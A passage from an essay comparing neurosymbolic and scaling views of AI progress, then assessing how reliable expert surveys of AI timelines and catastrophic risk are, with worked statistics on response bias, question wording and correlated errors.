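Jiayuan Mao, who worked on the last of these at MIT, told *Nature* that a neural network alone would need 700,000 examples to reach 99 percent accuracy. Her hybrid needed a tenth as many, and reached 92 percent with only 7,000. Marcus reports in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that one hybrid used nearly a hundred times less energy than its rival, though he adds that the hybrid was built for a single purpose. Sutton would expect such advantages, since he argues that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term.

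The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows why tools help language models. A player moves a stack of rings from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger ring on a smaller one. Eight rings take at least 2⁸ − 1 = 255 moves. Marcus cites research by Apple in which language models broke down at about this size when they could not run code. A model that gets each move right 99 percent of the time would finish without a mistake 8 percent of the time (0.99²⁵⁵ ≈ 0.08). At 99.9 percent per move, it would succeed 77 percent of the time. So a breakdown on a long puzzle may come from a small error rate instead of an inability to reason. A ten-line program makes no such errors, which is a good reason to let the model write one.

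Proof checkers such as Lean help in a different way. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of finding a valid argument for some step each time it tries. After 500 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is valid is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

Without a checker, nobody would know which attempt to keep. With one, the model can discard the failures and also train on the successes.

Marcus counts Lean as symbolic AI, and notes that the Riemann proof relied on a library of more than two million lines of mathematics written by hand. He is right that a language model alone did not produce a verified proof. But Lean mostly checks proofs rather than finding them, and a checker lets a program turn computing power into search and learning, which is what Sutton recommends. The hand-written library is better evidence for Marcus's view than Lean is.

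Sutton told *Nature* that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". If he objects mainly to the manual crafting, his criticism applies strongly to Cyc but only a little to Lean. In that case, the most useful question about a hybrid is how much of its knowledge people wrote in and how much it learned.

Marcus often uses a broader definition of neurosymbolic AI. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026), he pointed to leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which contained a large block of if-then rules with 486 branch points. He concluded that the agent was better "because it is neurosymbolic", not because of scaling. He has also written that all the world's software relies on symbol manipulation. If ordinary software counts as symbolic, every neural network in a commercial product is part of a neurosymbolic system,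 including the digit readers in the cheque machines of 1996, and no successful product could prove Marcus wrong.

Narrower versions of both views do make predictions:

| View | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sutton | Knowledge that people write in becomes less useful as computing grows | Larger models depend on it just as much, generation after generation |
| Marcus | Neural networks without symbolic tools stall on exact reasoning | Networks without such tools do as well as hybrids on long, unfamiliar problems |

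In July 2024 Marcus praised two hybrid systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, which had together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard by writing their proofs in ordinary language, without a proof checker. This is some evidence against the claim that networks need symbolic tools for contest problems. Hinton's petrol-engine comparison also looks weaker, because companies that build neural networks now routinely let them run code.

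Marcus's claim about Claude Code would be easy to test by running an older language model in the same software and the newest model without it. If the older model did nearly as well in the software as the newest one, and the newest did badly without it, the credit would belong to the hand-written rules. If performance depended mostly on the model, the credit would belong to training.

Marcus has made one prediction that is harder to reinterpret as correct after the fact. He says he forecast in 2024 that methods relying on formal checks would help mathematics more than other fields, because a computer can verify a proof but not a business plan. AI's progress in mathematics has outpaced its effects on the wider economy, although slow adoption could also explain that. Medicine and robotics would be better tests, because no program can certify that an answer in those fields is right. If language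 models improve almost as fast at diagnosis as they did at proofs, it will be hard to argue that proof checkers were the main reason for their progress in mathematics.

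## How far can surveys on AI timelines and risk be trusted?

Nobody in 1980 asked a large sample of AI researchers when machines would match people or which method would get them there. Researchers now regularly answer surveys about timing, and journalists and officials quote the results. These surveys are a much better record of opinion than the textbooks and grants of the symbolic era. But even a perfect survey in 1980 would probably have recorded researchers' mistaken belief that neural networks had little future.

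### The largest surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led the best-known surveys, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023, along with those from the 2022 survey.

It is still unclear how the 67 respondents to Michie's 1972 poll were recruited, but Grace's team disclosed how it chose its sample. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team listed everyone who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and found email addresses for 92 percent of them. About 18,500 addresses worked, and 15 percent of their owners replied. In 2022 the team had written to authors from only two conferences and received 738 replies, a response rate of 17 percent.

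A response rate of 15 percent could in principle hide a lot of bias. On one question, 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. If none of the nonrespondents would have done so, the share among all the researchers contacted would be only about 6 percent (0.15 × 38%). If all of them would have, it would be about 91 percent.

Neither extreme is plausible, because most people invited did not know they would be asked about extinction. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and offered $50. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 percent reached the end. AI Impacts' *FAQ* also reports that among researchers who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate for the chance of extinction or something similarly severe was 5 percent, the same as in the whole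 sample. So people with a special interest in AI risk cannot account for that figure.

Grace and colleagues defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as unaided machines that "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a much higher standard than Müller and Bostrom's, which required machines to do most professions as well as a typical person. Another group of respondents estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

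The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table shows when the average forecast reaches 50 percent.

| Survey | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier in the fourteen months before the next survey. OpenAI launched ChatGPT during those months. Forecasts for 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average. The size of the HLMI change suggests that at least one of the 2022 and 2023 forecasts was a poor guide, even though distant dates naturally move further when people become more optimistic.

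The team ran another round in 2024 but does not seem to have published the full results. The median forecast in that round was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054, but it did so in 2026. The 2023 respondents expected AI to be able to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems. They probably misjudged both which abilities would be hard for AI and how fast it would improve.

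### The same question in other words

Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better than people should be able to do every job. The forecast date for jobs should therefore be about the same as the date for tasks, but in the 2023 survey it was 69 years later. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent had to notice the contradiction.

Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap. People who got the jobs question had first estimated when four occupations, including surgeon and AI researcher, could be automated, and had named another they thought would be among the last. This may have made them think of jobs that are hard to automate.

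The choice of question also affects how much attention a forecast gets. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found evidence that the date for tasks gets far more attention than the date for jobs. When he combined the answers to both and used medians instead of averages, the 50 percent date moved from 2047 to 2073.

Answers also depend on whether people give a date or a probability. Half of the respondents to the HLMI question said how many years it would take to reach a given probability, and their median answer for a 50 percent chance was 20 years. The others, a similar group of researchers, gave the probability of HLMI within a given number of years. Their median was only 30 percent for 20 years and reached 50 percent at 40 years.

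A dispute over LEAP, the monthly expert panel, was about its answer options. Panelists read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress, and predicted what share of the panel would later pick each one as the closest match. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the slow description assumed a lot of progress. In that description, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. The survey offered no description in which AI stopped improving, and the label "slow" might have made faster progress seem normal.

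Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the LEAP report, replied that panelists were choosing the best match, so the slow option also covered anything slower. He agreed that the report should make this clear. He added that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

Events have weakened part of the objection. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems even in 2030, but AI was already finding them in mathematics by late 2026. However, a list of options can push people towards higher forecasts even if progress turns out to be fast. Giving a random half of the panel a list that includes stagnation would measure this effect. Murphy said that LEAP was testing its wording, though not necessarily in this way.

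### Why thousands of answers may count as ten

A survey team can reduce wording effects by asking a question in several ways and averaging the results. Correlated errors are harder to correct, because averaging removes only the mistakes that people make independently.

As with the growing field of the 1970s, the average of n people's forecasts has an expected squared error of σ²(r + (1 − r)/n), where σ² is the figure for one person and r is the average correlation between errors. For m people with unrelated errors it is σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people who would be as accurate as the n people in the survey, which statisticians call the effective sample size:

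m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nobody has measured r for AI researchers. For illustration, if r is 0.1, the effective size of the 2023 survey is:

2,778 / (1 + 2,777 × 0.1) ≈ 10

The 738 respondents to the 2022 survey would also count as about 10, so surveying nearly four times as many people would have added almost nothing. However large the survey, its effective size cannot exceed 1/r. If r is only 0.01, the 2,778 respondents count as about 97.

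This limit applies to how close the average forecast comes to the truth about AI. A survey of 2,778 AI researchers still measures what they believe much more precisely than a survey of 738. The confidence interval around the average forecast shrank between 2022 and 2023, but Grace and colleagues warn that this was because the sample grew, not because respondents had come to agree.

Disagreement among experts does not show that their errors are independent. Suppose five researchers answer 2040, 2045, 2050, 2055 and 2060, and the same false assumption has added ten years to every answer. Without it, their answers would have ranged from 2030 to 2050, which is just as wide, so no one could detect the mistake from the answers alone.

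Researchers can estimate r, the correlation between experts' errors, from questions whose answers are now known. If nearly everyone errs in the same direction on most of these questions, r is high. LEAP's early forecasts about mathematics and programming seem to fit this pattern, but there are too few of them for a reliable estimate.

### How a view of method moves a date

A shared belief about which methods will work is a likely source of correlated error. Suppose an expert thinks human-level AI has an 80 percent chance of arriving by some date if current methods are enough, but only a 10 percent chance if they are not. (These numbers are invented.) The expert's forecast then depends on how likely current methods are to be enough. If the expert puts that at 30 percent, the forecast is:

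0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 10% = 31%

If the expert puts it at 70 percent, the forecast is:

0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 10% = 59%

The forecast nearly doubles, even though the expert has changed neither conditional estimate. If most of the field based its view of method on the same few results, most forecasts would be off in the same direction.

A survey about dates records only the final forecast, the 31 or the 59 percent. If researchers also gave the figures behind it, a reader who disagreed with them about method could change the weight and keep the other figures. The reader could also see how much to change the forecast when new evidence about method arrived. In the AAAI's survey, 76 percent of respondents doubted that scaling current approaches would produce AGI, so many of them would probably choose a weight closer to 30 percent than to 70.

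Not all experts work out their forecasts this way. Müller and Bostrom found no meaningful connection between the approaches people favoured and the dates they gave, and some respondents might invent the extra figures. But LEAP's panelists did connect the two when explaining their forecasts for the Millennium Prize problems. Asking experts about method would at least show which of them connect it to their forecasts.

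### Who answers, and how far apart they are

In the 1970s AI researchers seemed to agree on the symbolic approach partly because people who worked on neural networks no longer counted as AI researchers. Grace's team chooses whom to survey by where they publish, which is better than asking a few leaders whom to include. In 2023 the team added four more publications and conferences, including the AAAI conference, the traditional home of symbolic AI. The researchers this added gave similar answers to the rest, so the earlier results did not depend much on the choice of conferences.

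A survey that draws its sample from published authors will miss many people who build AI at companies and no longer publish, and their views may differ. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical that AI could speed up its own development explosively. Company researchers see new systems first, but they also have more reason to believe in them. It is hard to say which group is the better guide, so a survey that includes both should report their answers separately.

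The year 2047 is also only one date within a wide range. The average forecast in the 2023 survey gives HLMI a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2031 and an 80 percent chance by 2110. Someone who planned only for the 2040s would be ignoring the chance that it arrives much earlier.

An average can also hide disagreement between people. Asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the lowest 15 percent of respondents said 4 percent or less, and the highest 15 percent said 75 percent or more. Adamczewski found a similar split on whether machines could do every job by 2080 or 2100, with one large cluster of answers near zero and another near certainty. If the two clusters were equally large, the average would be about 50 percent, which almost nobody in either cluster believes.

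Experts have erred in both directions, so readers can't correct their forecasts by always adjusting them the same way. Simon, Good and Minsky expected human-level AI too soon, while the Dartmouth audience of 2006 was probably too pessimistic. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), written by an academic AI researcher, offers a reason for the change. The AI winters gave the field a reputation for overpromising, so academics became wary of predictions and put more weight on rigorous results.

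A habit like that can outlast the evidence for it. But researchers who have just watched AI help a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis could make the opposite mistake and expect equally fast progress in fields where computers can't check the answers.

### Why risk answers are harder to check

In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked about extreme risks in four ways. In one question, respondents assumed that HLMI would exist and divided 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Each respondent also got one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

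| Question | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome of HLMI, such as extinction | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| The same, because people cannot control AI | 10% | 19% | 51% |
| AI causes extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 14% | 41% |

Survey respondents who were asked how likely AI is to cause extinction or disempowerment through loss of control gave higher probabilities than those who were asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI in general. These answers are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause either outcome and cannot be more likely than all of them together. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

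In the same survey, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. People with at least 20 years in their field were only slightly less likely to give a figure that high.

People may also struggle to express very small probabilities. Bouchard notes that in an earlier study, members of the public gave human extinction by 2100 a median chance of 5 percent when they answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. AI Impacts doubts that this explains its own results, because a researcher who means one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would probably type 0 or 1, not 5. This argument is reasonable, but it does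 not show that 5 percent is accurate.

Time tests forecasts of dates much better than forecasts of risk. Suppose one group gives a catastrophe this century a 5 percent chance and another gives it 0.5 percent. If the century passes safely, the first group will have given that result a 95 percent chance and the second 99.5 percent. The evidence favours the second group by only:

0.995 / 0.95 ≈ 1.05 to 1

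A catastrophe would favour the first group's forecast by ten to one, but it might leave nobody alive to compare the forecasts. If a forecast of 5 percent persuades governments to take precautions that work, the safe result does not show that the forecast was too high. Forecasters' short-term records do not show whose long-run forecasts to trust either, because the 2022 tournament found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and views of long-run risk.

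Forecasts of smaller and nearer disasters are easier to check. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk. The study counted more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses as a catastrophe. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing one between 2025 and 2030. If they are right, we should expect more than 1.8 of the 18, on average, to do so (18 × 10%). If none does, that will be some evidence that the experts were too worried.

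These answers sound far more alarming than LEAP's, but the two groups could agree completely about what AI will do, because they were asked about harms of very different sizes. A global AI catastrophe, as LEAP defines it, kills more than a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people, while a single hurricane can cause losses of $100 billion. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that LEAP's median expert gave such a catastrophe only a 0.08 percent chance by 2030 if AI progresses slowly, and 1 percent if it progresses rapidly.

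Opinions about policy are just as easy to compare badly. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, only 35 percent of Grace's respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The surveys asked different questions, and a person can feel most optimistic about somewhat slower progress yet oppose a policy to bring it about. Researchers may well have become more worried in those three years, but comparing these two figures can't establish that.

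### Is there anything better than asking experts?

A defender of expert surveys could object that these cautions rest on a single case, chosen because the experts turned out to be wrong. Suppose ten fields each have a 10 percent chance of settling on the wrong method. If the fields are independent, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If expert consensus failed in one field out of ten, historians would write about that field and mostly ignore the other nine. So the history of symbolic AI cannot show how often expert consensus fails. But it does show how a consensus can fail, and a reader can check whether a survey left out dissenters without knowing how common that problem is.

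When experts in other sciences agree, they are often right, as astronomers are about the date of the next eclipse and doctors are about whether smoking causes cancer. These experts can test their beliefs against many past observations. AI researchers around 1970 were also right about what they could test, such as the limits of a single adjustable layer, but they wrongly inferred that neural networks would never amount to much. Survey respondents make a similar forecast when they estimate when machines will outperform people at everything, because the answer depends on methods that may not exist yet.

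AI Impacts makes the most practical argument for the surveys. Governments deciding how strictly to regulate AI already rely on some guess about its future, even if nobody states it. The guesses of thousands of informed people are probably better than an unstated one. But the survey answers can also be compared with other sources.

Superforecasters have no clear advantage over experts. In the 2022 tournament they underestimated AI's test scores by more than the experts did, and in 2026 their median date for AGI was only three years earlier than the LEAP experts' median.

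Trend extrapolation relies less on opinion. Grace and colleagues tried a rough version, asking researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they joined it. An area that covered a third of the distance in ten years would need another 20 at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years implied by the average HLMI forecast and much shorter than the 93 years forecast for automating every job. This method ignores acceleration, although 60 percent of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field.

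Extrapolation works badly when progress is uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers. Language models improved at this sharply when people prompted them to work step by step, rather than gradually as the models grew. A trend drawn from earlier scores would have missed the jump, much as forecasts for Go missed AlphaGo.

Explicit models make their assumptions easier to inspect than surveys do. One such model uses the size of the brain to estimate how much computing it would take to train a comparable system, and then estimates when someone could afford it. In the comparison that Grace and colleagues cite, this model's median date was 2052. A model of when it will be possible to simulate a whole brain had a median of 2064, and one based on research insights gave a date after 3000. Readers can see which assumptions produce these differences,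 but they still need the kind of judgment about method that they wanted from experts to choose between the models.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed all these approaches for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and they argue that this strengthens the evidence because the methods are independent. They probably overstate that independence. The people who answer surveys, bet in markets and build models have all seen the same new AI systems, and many read one another's forecasts. Agreement between the three methods may therefore be little stronger as evidence than any one of them.

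Their advice on how to use forecasts is more convincing. They recommend that governments prepare for several possible futures, including very early AGI, and decide in advance which events should change their plans. One example is an AI system that can complete a software project of several weeks on its own. If a government had prepared its response before such a system appeared, it could act even if the survey forecasts turned out to be too early or too late.
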